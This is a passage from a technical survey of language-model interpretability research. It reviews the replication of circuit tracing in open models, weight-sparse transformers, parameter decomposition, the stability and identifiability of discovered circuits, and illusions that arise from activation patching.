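In their joint assessment of August 2025, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors report that several groups had written their own versions of the method. Besides *circuit-tracer*, EleutherAI had a separate library, and Goodfire applied its own version to GPT-2. The groups reproduced many of the original findings. Their graphs generally made sense, though some parts were missing or impossible to interpret. The behaviours were less "exciting" than Haiku's because the models were smaller. The assessment is not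 fully independent, since its contributors include lead researchers from the original work.

The two-step circuit linking Dallas to Austin has the best support. According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, the circuit for such questions in Gemma 2 2B looks similar to the one in Claude, a far larger model. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) presents a newer version of the Dallas graph that includes attention units as nodes.

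Arora and colleagues found the same steps without transcoders. They wrote 50 questions about state capitals for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and traced the answers through individual MLP neurons. For the Dallas question, the automatic search returned 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These matched the groups Lindsey and colleagues had described.

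The match between the groups is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers knew which groups they were looking for when they chose the 23 neurons. The interventions are more convincing. Changing the strength of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and suppressing "Texas" led the model to name the capitals of other states. Adjusting just one "say a capital" neuron was enough to make the model name the state instead of the capital on most questions in the dataset. The researchers thus reached much the same account using a different model and a different unit of analysis.

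Other methods also support the account of addition. Ameisen and colleagues found features similar to the heuristic neurons that Nikankin and colleagues had described in open models. They also described the connections between these features, extending the "bag of heuristics" to what they call a "graph of heuristics".

### Do open models plan their rhymes?

Attempts to reproduce the result on poetry have been less successful. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, which has one author from Anthropic, tested five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. It sets two requirements for planning. The first is forward planning, in which a representation of a future word causes the model to write that word. The second is backward planning, in which the same representation also affects the words leading up to it.

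Qwen3-14B meets both requirements over a very short distance. When it completes "Someone who handles financial records is", features for "accountant" are active before it writes "an", and they help it produce "an" rather than "a". Zeroing such features made the model less accurate on prompts that call for "an". Smaller models had some of these features but often produced the wrong article.

When writing couplets, the larger Qwen models appear to begin the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that detect the approaching line ending cause the model to attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound. Suppressing the features for that sound and activating those for another led the larger models to produce the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. They normally rhyme about 60% of the time.

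To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from the altered lines and, with the new rhyme still activated, had the models finish them. The models were no more likely to produce that rhyme after an altered line than after the original one, so the changes to the earlier words had apparently done little to set up the rhyme.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, looked for a plan at the line break in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Activating a word's features there made that word the first of the new line in 703 of 720 samples and left the rhyme unchanged. The transcoders might have missed the relevant features, so Jacopin also ran a test that didn't use transcoders. He replaced the whole residual stream at the line break, in every layer, with values from a nearly identical poem that had a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines,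 compared with 4 at baseline.

These models may be too small to plan, or Haiku may have learned a method that they did not. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's activations, to predict the rhyme word from the line break. These probes did much better than probes predicting a word equally far ahead in ordinary text, and comparisons across Qwen, Gemma and Llama models suggest that this ability emerges as models get larger. But a probe can find information that the model does not use. None of these studies reproduces the full claim about Haiku, that a word chosen at the line break determines both the rhyme and the structure of the line.

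### A test on a known circuit

The greater-than task allows a more direct check, because Hanna and colleagues had already described how GPT-2 small performs it. In Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features on the same model. They traced one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and selected the features with the greatest influence on the ten most likely answers. They then varied the start year and measured what each feature contributed to every possible end year.

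Many of the features were relevant. Several were most active just before the larger number in a sequence. One of these also responded to a date in Roman numerals. The method found these features without the carefully designed patching experiments used in the original study.

The details matched less well. The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" favoured late years almost regardless of the start year, so it would promote 62 even after 90. Another feature affected the output only for start years from 06 to 14, and a third only for 11. These narrow features look more like entries in a table than like the neurons in the original study, whose summed outputs roughly compute greater-than across many start years. The transcoder also produced a feature that favours even end years after odd start years. This feature also responds to contrasting pairs such as "pros and cons", and it has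 no clear equivalent in the original study.

Goodfire suggests that choosing features from many prompts might remove some of the irrelevant ones. The measurements also treat each feature separately, although the model's answer depends on how features act together. The differences therefore do not show that either account is wrong, but a researcher with only the transcoder's features might have missed the simple comparison that the neurons perform.

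### General rules and lookup tables

Goodfire's narrow features resemble the "shattering" described earlier, in which a transcoder represents a general rule as many special cases. A graph of one prompt then shows only the cases that apply to that prompt. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors explain that training rewards a transcoder for preserving information but not the shape in which the model arranges it.

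Addition is the clearest example. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix account, one rule, adding angles on a circle, covers all 100 pairs of last digits. A transcoder instead has separate features for particular pairs, such as 6 and 9 or 7 and 8.

Both descriptions give the right answer for 36 + 59. But if the model adds angles, moving a number slightly around the circle should shift the answer in a regular way, which a list of separate entries gives no reason to expect. Someone who studied only the graph could therefore predict the answer to one sum correctly and still misunderstand how the model generalises.

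Ameisen and colleagues see the two accounts as largely compatible. They regard the rough and exact paths as versions of the separate calculations on different circles. They also found important features that the circles cannot describe, such as those for sums beginning with 9, so the helix may be incomplete too. They acknowledge that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation, and that some of the less interpretable ones could be by-products of an underlying circular representation.

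As a remedy, the joint assessment proposes merging graphs from many related prompts and looking for what they share. This would not help where the graphs lack the relevant step. According to the assessment, error nodes are often so common that researchers cannot trace the important circuits. The graphs also hold attention patterns fixed, so they omit steps that work by changing those patterns. One such step is a crucial link between the "opposite" features and "large" in the French version of the "opposite of small" prompt. Likewise, the graphs for written reasoning do not explain why the model attends to the user's suggested answer.

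### Larger models and automatic labels

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* describes itself as the largest study of feature circuits in open models, and it covers models of up to 14 billion parameters. It attributes the scarcity of larger studies partly to a lack of open transcoders. The Qwen3 models it studied also struggle with complex tasks such as those in Anthropic's case study of written reasoning, so the researchers could not look for the same mechanism in these models.

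*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends circuit tracing to Gemma 3 4B, which accepts images as well as text, but still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit from each graph. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates the labelling and grouping of features, and tests the procedure on 15 existing graphs from one model. The grouping ignores each feature's layer and token position, and how the features influence one another. The researchers have also begun to compare neurons with transcoder features on the state-capital graphs, where automatic labels would let them describe both with the same procedure.

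## Can a model be trained or rewritten so that its circuits are easier to read?

Circuit tracing replaces a model's MLP blocks with a more readable approximation, which leaves part of the computation unexplained. Researchers have tried to avoid this by training new models with so few connections that a person can follow them, or by splitting an existing model's weights into simpler parts.

### Training with almost all weights at zero

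Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight could return later if an update made it large enough. Training began with dense matrices, and the share of nonzero weights fell to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

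In a weight-sparse model, each neuron connects to only a few coordinates, or channels, of the residual stream, whereas in a dense model it reads from and writes to all of them. This discourages the model from spreading one concept over many channels. It also allows much finer circuits than those made of attention heads. A node is one neuron, one channel inside an attention head, or one read from or write to the residual stream, and an edge is one nonzero weight.

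The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, the model must follow a variable's name with ".add" if the variable holds a set, or "+=" if it holds a string. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right token. They mean-ablated every node outside the circuit, replacing its activation with its average over the training text.

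Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall loss on code. Ablating only the circuit for a task severely damaged performance on that task. Making a model wider without adding nonzero weights improved its predictions and made its circuits smaller.

### Closing quotes and counting brackets

A Python string that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one, and the same goes for single marks. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works in two steps:

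1. In the first MLP block, one neuron is active on either kind of opening mark. Another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. It therefore attends from the end of the string to the opening mark, copies the type, and promotes the matching closing mark.

The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, including the 9 in the circuit. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could trace such a circuit without knowing the task in advance, but they are less hopeful about their other examples.

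One of these circuits determines whether the model ends a list with "]" or "]]". An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head applies a threshold to that average to detect a nested list. In an invented example with a threshold of 0.15, a nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, above the threshold, and a flat list with one in 10 tokens has an average of 0.1, below it. But if the nested list grows to 40 tokens without more opening brackets, its average falls to 0.05, and the model should wrongly end it with "]".

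The sparse model did make this mistake on long lists. Unmatched opening brackets in a comment caused the opposite mistake, and the model closed a flat list with "]]". These tests are strong evidence for the circuit because they confirmed predictions of errors on new inputs. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, though possibly for a different reason.

The bracket diagram is also less complete than the one for quotation marks. It leaves out 59 channels and neurons with 1,217 connections, and the researchers merged some parts that seemed redundant.

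Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors multiply solid blocks of numbers efficiently but gain little from zeros scattered among them. Gao and colleagues also struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect the method to produce a leading model or to fully explain one.

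### Does the small circuit match the sparse model?

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks, and the advantage was less consistent on the third. The circuits looked readable, but several tests suggested that pruning had found mechanisms the models did not use:

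- **A nonsense task:** Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that continued sentences about girls with "when" and sentences about boys with "is", with over 95% accuracy. The real task, choosing "she" or "he", took about 10 nodes.
- **Missing attention:** In the original model, one head attended strongly to the name that determined the pronoun. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every token.
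- **Wrong generalisation:** In a simplified IOI task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" for the first of two people. It was right 81% of the time when both had the same gender. Many pruned circuits were almost always wrong on these sentences, because they chose the opposite of the second person's gender. This rule had worked on every sentence used for pruning.

Drori used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits. Mean ablation would have required about 100 nodes for the pronoun task, though Drori later wrote that it might have been more faithful. Gao and colleagues used mean ablation, so their circuits may not have the same faults. But they acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass a stricter test, which replaces supposedly irrelevant activations with values from other text. Drori blames the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training is a good idea.

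### Can people understand a single weight?

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid pruning by studying one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes short Python functions that describe those places with conditions such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

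To test a function, they restored the weight only where the function applies. The function passes if this recovers at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring the weight everywhere else recovers no more than 25%. It must also apply to at most half of all tokens, because otherwise a function that applies to every token would pass. They repeated the test on ten samples of new text and counted only weights that passed reliably.

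| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, Python code | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model, stories | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense, general text | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. Reliable descriptions were most common for the weights that affected predictions most. But even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights failed the test. Some may have a clear role that a short function of nearby tokens cannot express. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation.

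### Do ordinary models work the same way?

Researchers could understand a sparse model perfectly and still learn little about the dense models that people use, because training under such a severe restriction might favour algorithms that a dense model would never learn. The study of state tracking described earlier shows that even ordinary models can learn different algorithms for the same task.

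Gao and colleagues offer some evidence that sparse and dense models are similar. Tokens that are hard for one to predict tend to be hard for the other, about as consistently as for two dense models that started from different random weights. This is weak evidence about mechanisms, because a token can be hard for any model to predict if the text gives few clues to it.

They tested the connection more directly by training a sparse model alongside an existing four-layer dense model. Small networks called "bridges" translated between the two models' activations before every attention and MLP block. Training rewarded the pair for matching the dense model's predictions even when a forward pass started in one model and finished in the other.

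They then edited single channels in the sparse model and used the bridges to translate each change to the dense model. Editing the channel for the type of quotation mark made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. Editing a channel for lines that should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The bridges can therefore find directions that influence the dense model, but two edits do not show that the two models compute their answers by the same steps.

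The researchers hope that sparse models as capable as GPT-3 will reveal patterns to look for in larger dense models. They also suggest training bridged models on narrow but important behaviours, such as deception. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao describes having to train a special model as a downside of the approach, but accepts it because the resulting circuits are so clean. In particular, this training guarantees that there are no "interference weights", which make dense models hard to read.

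### Large weights that do nothing useful

Ameisen and colleagues found in circuit tracing that two units that share the residual stream can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together. An interference weight is a connection that exists only because the stream has too few dimensions to keep the units separate, and it either has no effect on the model's predictions or makes them worse.

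In 2025, a note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread suggested that describing a whole model might depend on whether researchers can ignore interference weights. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson looked for these weights in a trained one-layer model. They replaced the MLP block with transcoder features and calculated every direct connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The model's 2.9 million parameters became about 331 million connections.

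In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model has to predict "E" after "IN", but the largest direct weight from "IN" promotes "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training text, so the weight can only make predictions worse. Other connections outweigh it, so it has little effect. A researcher who read the largest weights as the model's knowledge would be misled here. For a feature that detects Chinese text, however, the largest weights were sensible.

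A connection's measured effect on real text was a much better guide to its importance than its size was. Turner and colleagues found that removing the 70% of connections with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01, while removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The connections with the strongest effects were all helpful, but those with moderate effects were a mix of helpful and harmful.

Even when interference is ignored, the model is not simple. In a random sample, almost half of the connections improved predictions at least slightly. The researchers estimate that 2.4% of connections provide 90% of the total benefit, but that is still about 8 million connections, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. They conclude that further progress depends on finding better units rather than on better filtering.

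### Splitting an existing model's weights

Parameter decomposition looks for such units in the weights themselves. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple parts:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Each part reads its input along one direction, v_c, and writes its output along another, u_c. Training favours a set of parts in which the model needs only a few on any token. It also requires the output to stay nearly the same when any combination of the parts not needed on that token is ablated, including combinations that an optimiser selects to maximise the change in output.

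This requirement addresses the problem that Drori found. Suppose one part adds 2 to a logit and another subtracts 2. Ablating both leaves the logit unchanged, so they seem irrelevant even though the model uses them. Ablating only one changes the logit and reveals its effect. In a comment on Drori's post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition recommended the same kind of test for pruned circuits.

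Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters and obtained about 10,000 active parts, of which the model needed an average of 205 per token. Many attention parts spanned several heads. For instance, one pair of parts accounted for attention to recent tokens across a whole layer.

After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. A graph of 14 parts predicted ">" correctly when the researchers ablated everything else at once, but it failed completely when the optimiser chose the ablations. A graph for predicting ">" after "u" passed this harder test, but it had 162 parts. Small circuits that work under only one kind of ablation may therefore leave out most of the computation.

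The decomposition is still far from exact. With only the necessary parts active, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. A longer search for damaging ablations also broke it. As a practical test, the researchers edited one part by hand to make the model turn emoticons into surprised faces. The edit worked, but fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects.

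Larger models have proved difficult. When Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied the method to one matrix of Gemma 2 2B, the resulting parts seemed to have no consistent meaning. A language model was given four texts that activated the same part and one that did not, and it picked the odd one out 20% of the time, no better than guessing. The paper's own method scored 62%. It learns SAE-like features together with the parts and uses each feature to switch one part on or off. It omits the requirement to survive every combination of ablations, so it lacks that protection against misleadingly small circuits. The requirement had mixed or negative effects in the paper's tests.

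Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a weight matrix as the product of two matrices with many zeros, so that each intermediate unit has few connections. Computing this approximation requires little or no text. They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small with such products, then fine-tuned the nonzero values. The resulting model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights, and required less than 1% as much text as that model.

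When these units replaced single matrices in models with up to 27 billion parameters, their circuits also needed fewer connections than circuits made of transcoder features. The difference is partly due to the design, since transcoder features connect to almost every coordinate and these units cannot. Having few connections helps a reader only if they connect meaningful things, but in an ordinary model many of these connections lead to single coordinates of the residual stream.

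## Would a second study find the same circuit?

A second study could agree with the first about how a model performs a task and still list mostly different edges. To compare two circuits, researchers usually calculate the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one circuit. If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 72, they contain 128 different edges, so the index is 72/128, or about 0.56.

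### New prompts and new settings

Méloux and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.56 between circuits when they repeated one search on slightly different data. They ran EAP-IG on IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. In each case they used bootstrapping, a standard way to estimate how much a result depends on the sample. They made 100 datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original, with repeats allowed, and ran the whole search on each. They also tried newly generated prompts and paraphrases. In the table, circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

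| What changed | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples of the same prompts | 0.561 | 44% |
| Newly generated prompts | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Surprisingly, new data changed the circuits less than bootstrapping did, although bootstrapping is meant to imitate the effect of collecting new data. The figure of 0.56 may therefore overstate how much two careful studies would differ. The paraphrase figure may be too favourable because it leaves out subject-verb agreement. Circuits varied more in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small, which suggests that they may be less stable in larger models. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose a minimum average index of 0.8, over at least 100 bootstrap samples, for calling a circuit stable.

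Some of the variation comes from the model rather than the search method. When the edges of GPT-2 small were patched exactly, one prompt at a time, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. An edge with a mean effect of 0.10 might typically have an effect between 0.05 and 0.15 on a given prompt. EAP's estimates varied even more, with standard deviations often above the mean.

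Averaging over 100 prompts shrinks an uncertainty of 50% to about 5%, which would matter little if researchers only wanted the average scores. But a circuit also needs a cut-off, and edges with scores close to it drop in and out as the prompts change, so small fluctuations in the scores can produce quite different circuits.

Changing the settings sometimes had a larger effect than changing the data. On the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama, changing how scores were averaged and activations were replaced cut the overlap to 0.09. On IOI, a simpler variant of EAP-IG cut it to 0.07. These figures overstate the disagreement because the circuits were tiny. The 0.07 overlap came from circuits of nine and six edges that shared one edge. All the IOI circuits in this comparison also gave different outputs from the model on at least 69% of prompts, so the result is weak evidence about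 circuits that reproduce the model's behavior.

### A less noisy score

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of the instability to the formula for EAP-IG. Multiplying the average gradient by the total change in the activation works well if the activation changes by the same amount in every step between the corrupted and clean inputs. Their method, CEAP, does not need that assumption:

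CEAP score = sum over the steps of (gradient at the step) × (change in the activation during the step)

Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first of two steps and from 0.9 to 1 in the second. The metric rises by the same amount as the activation in the first step and stays flat in the second, so the true effect is 0.9. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 1 by the average gradient of 0.5, which gives 0.5. CEAP multiplies each step's gradient by the change in that step and adds the results, which gives 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9.

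Wu and colleagues prove that when an output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP ranks the branches in the order of their true effects, which EAP-IG may fail to do. For each task, they compared the circuits found from four samples of 1,000 prompts in four GPT-2 and Pythia models. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, with similar faithfulness. They attribute most of the extreme faithfulness scores on single prompts to division by a number close to zero, which happens when the full model barely distinguishes the two answers.

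### Do different methods agree?

Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with RelP on six tasks in five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the highest-scoring 10% of units. They defined the task's circuit as all units selected on at least half of the prompts.

The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23 when the units were attention heads and MLP blocks, and 0.16 when they were neurons. Two circuits of 16 components that share six would have an index of 0.23. The overlap is greater than chance would produce, since two random selections of 10% of the components would have an index of about 0.05. But EAP-IG's circuits for two *different* tasks had an index of 0.56, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

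The methods tend to select different parts of the model. EAP-IG selects more components from early layers, and in the two Gemma models its circuits were 93.5% and 98.5% MLP blocks. The comparison cannot show which method is closer to the true circuits.

Arbitrary choices within one method can also change the circuit it finds. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) changed the order in which ACDC tests the attention heads within each layer. The numbering of heads has no meaning, so the order should make no difference. But on IOI, the circuits had 353 edges on average, and only 174 edges appeared in all of them. EAP's circuits also changed when the researchers replaced the names in the prompts with others.

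### Is the circuit about the task?

Li and Subramani also tested whether a task's circuit is consistent, meaning it uses the same units on different prompts for that task, and specific, meaning it matters more for that task than other tasks' circuits do.

Reuse measures consistency as the average share of each prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. Suppose the circuits for three prompts are {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, E, F}. Only A and B appear in at least half of them, so A and B form the task's circuit. They make up two-thirds of each of the first two circuits and one-third of the third, so reuse is 56%.

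The specificity gap is the drop in a task's accuracy when its own circuit is ablated, minus the average drop when the other tasks' circuits are ablated. If ablating the addition circuit lowers addition accuracy by 60 percentage points, and ablating the other tasks' circuits lowers it by an average of 55, the gap is 5 points.

| Units | Method | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
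| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of whole components were consistent but hardly specific. Using neurons instead made the circuits specific but inconsistent. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits made of SAE features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

The size of the units explains much of the result for components. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, so a 10% circuit contains about 23. If nearly all of these are MLP blocks, of which the model has only 26, circuits for different tasks are almost certain to overlap. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. Of these, 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of the heads mostly attended to the beginning-of-text marker, which contains no information about any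 task.

The low reuse of neurons may partly reflect the size of the circuits. These models have between 229,000 and 350,000 neurons, so a 10% circuit contains at least 22,900. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 for subject-verb agreement, so most neurons in a 10% circuit may contribute little and could plausibly vary from prompt to prompt. Ablating the few neurons that did recur reduced accuracy more than ablating the same number of random neurons, and the difference was about half of the models' original accuracy. IOI was an exception, as ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

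### Several circuits that all work

Even a perfect search might find more than one circuit. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if enough data would determine it uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests make a circuit identifiable, using networks small enough to check every possible circuit.

One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, then whether only the second is.

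In this network, 85 circuits reproduced the function perfectly. On average, each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logical steps in 536 different ways. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' variables under patching. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, 159 in total.

Two circuits count as different here even if they differ by only one connection, and the networks were not transformers. Widening the layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000, which suggests that size makes the problem worse. But training one network on several functions at once reduced the number, and language models also learn many things at once. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether the problem is as serious in large language models.

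Chen and colleagues looked for competing circuits in GPT-2 small. They trained masks to select edges, set all other edges to zero, and penalised each new mask for reusing edges from earlier ones. Two of the IOI circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt but shared only 96 edges, for a Jaccard index of 0.04. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20 runs. Without the penalty, when the runs differed only in their random starting points, 20 edges appeared in every run.

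Chen and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism performs the task. But the 11 recurring edges are hard to dismiss. Twenty random selections of this size would almost never share even one edge, and these 11 recurred despite a penalty designed to prevent reuse. With these edges alone, the model favoured the right name more than 90% of the time.

Three of these edges reached 86.7%. They form a single path from the token embeddings through the first MLP block to the value input of one head in layer 10, and from there to the output. Wang and colleagues had classified this head as a negative name mover, which lowers the logits of names. In the three-edge circuit, the head receives no information about where to attend, so it presumably attends to every token equally and lowers the logit of the repeated name twice, which leaves the other name with the higher logit. In the full model, the same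 head usually makes the right answer less likely. If this explanation is correct, the small circuit performs the task by a method the full model does not use.

Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. When the researchers searched separately on prompts with each order of names, they also found sparse circuits that contained none of the three edges.

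Stricter requirements on a circuit leave fewer alternatives. With Edge Pruning, another way to train masks, the lowest overlap between two IOI circuits was 0.06 when training rewarded only predicting the right name, and 0.34 when it rewarded matching the model's predictions for the whole vocabulary.

### One task, several mechanisms

Some differences between circuits may be real, because a model can process different prompts for the same task in different ways. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompts' templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but had almost nothing in common across groups. OpenAI's weight-sparse models also used different circuits for different templates.

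This is compatible with the overlap of 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. That figure is for circuits averaged over whole datasets, and averaging can hide differences between prompts. It also does not cover subject-verb agreement.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced what made each attention head attend to a particular token. They looked for signals from earlier components whose removal would stop the head from attending to that token. Their method doesn't require a corrupted prompt or a replacement model.

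In GPT-2 small, the IOI circuits formed two clusters according to which name came first. In Pythia-160M, they formed more clusters, which followed the wording of the prompts. One name-mover head in GPT-2 small was active in both clusters but received different signals in each. The head used cues about the second item in a pair when the correct name came second, as in "Jack and Kelly … Jack", and more general cues about repeated structure when the correct name came first. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive rather than conclusive.

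An ordinary search would merge such mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed this by mixing addition prompts with entity-binding prompts and searching for one circuit in Llama 3.1 8B. The circuits found for each task separately did not transfer, with the addition circuit scoring −0.17 for faithfulness on entity binding and the entity-binding circuit scoring 0.12 on addition. But the circuit from the mixed data scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as high as the separate circuits scored on their own tasks. Almost all of its edges came from one or both of the separate circuits. High faithfulness is therefore not evidence that a circuit contains only one mechanism.

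The researchers then varied the prompts within a task, for example by adding a third person to IOI or asking about a different position in a list. They compared 136 pairs of variants across four tasks and three models, and checked whether each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. Both circuits did in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. A one-way result could mean that one circuit contains the other, so only the 7 pairs are strong evidence of separate mechanisms.

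As a remedy, Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by their edge scores before searching for circuits. Their procedure completely separated different tasks. It also mostly separated the variants in the seven pairs, though the resulting circuits showed a clear division in only four cases. For the other 129 pairs, it was not consistently better than splitting the prompts at random.

### When patching a direction creates the effect

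Researchers often patch one direction in a model's activations instead of a whole component. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found that this can change the output as predicted even if the model does not normally use the direction. Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input x:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first unit + 2 × second unit + 1 × third unit = x

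Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first varies with x but has no effect on the output, and the second would have an effect but is always 0. Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and patch in the activations from x = 5 along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The hidden units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch only uses variation in the first unit to activate the second, although it appears to show where the network stores x.

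Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in IOI. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn a direction in the MLP block of layer 8 that seemed to encode the order of the names. Patching this direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, but patching the whole block, which includes the direction, slightly increased the difference. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the block's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. They concluded that the direction was mostly an illusion.

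Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test also rejects good explanations. In the three-unit network, patching the third unit gives the correct output of 5. Removing the part of that direction that cannot affect the output reduces the result to 1.8, so the test would reject the unit that carries the signal. Wu and colleagues also point out that the patch in layer 8 changed the model's preferred name on just 4.2% of prompts, which they would interpret as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit difference because several components may perform the same function, so that none can change the answer alone.

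The objection weakens the test but does not explain why patching a direction has a large effect when patching the whole block has almost none. Comparing the two effects is a simple check for anyone who uses DAS. A mismatch matters less if the goal is to control the model, because a direction that reliably changes the output is useful for that even if the model itself never uses it that way.

### Random networks as a control

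In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and colleagues warn that methods for analysing circuits are prone to false positives. The title refers to a brain-imaging experiment in which a standard analysis detected apparent brain activity in a dead salmon. If a method finds equally convincing explanations in a trained network and in one with random weights, its results are not evidence of what the trained network learned.

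Makelov and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues that applied this kind of control to image models. It found that a popular class of methods for highlighting important pixels was not sensitive to whether the model had been trained. For circuits, trained masks partly failed the similar test by Conmy and colleagues described earlier. Li and Subramani compared circuits with random sets of units, and Rai and colleagues compared their groups of prompts with random groups. Those controls are useful, but they do not test whether the same search would find a circuit in an untrained model.

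### What could stay the same

The Jaccard index counts every edge equally, so it can make two circuits look more different than they are. Suppose two circuits of 100 edges each share the 10 that produce most of the behaviour and 20 minor ones. Their index is 30/170, or 0.18, although a person might describe them the same way. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that weighting edges by importance might reveal a stable "functional core". The 11 edges that survived Chen and colleagues' penalty and the small set of important neurons in Li and Subramani's study both fit this idea, but neither result shows that the core explains how the model does the task.

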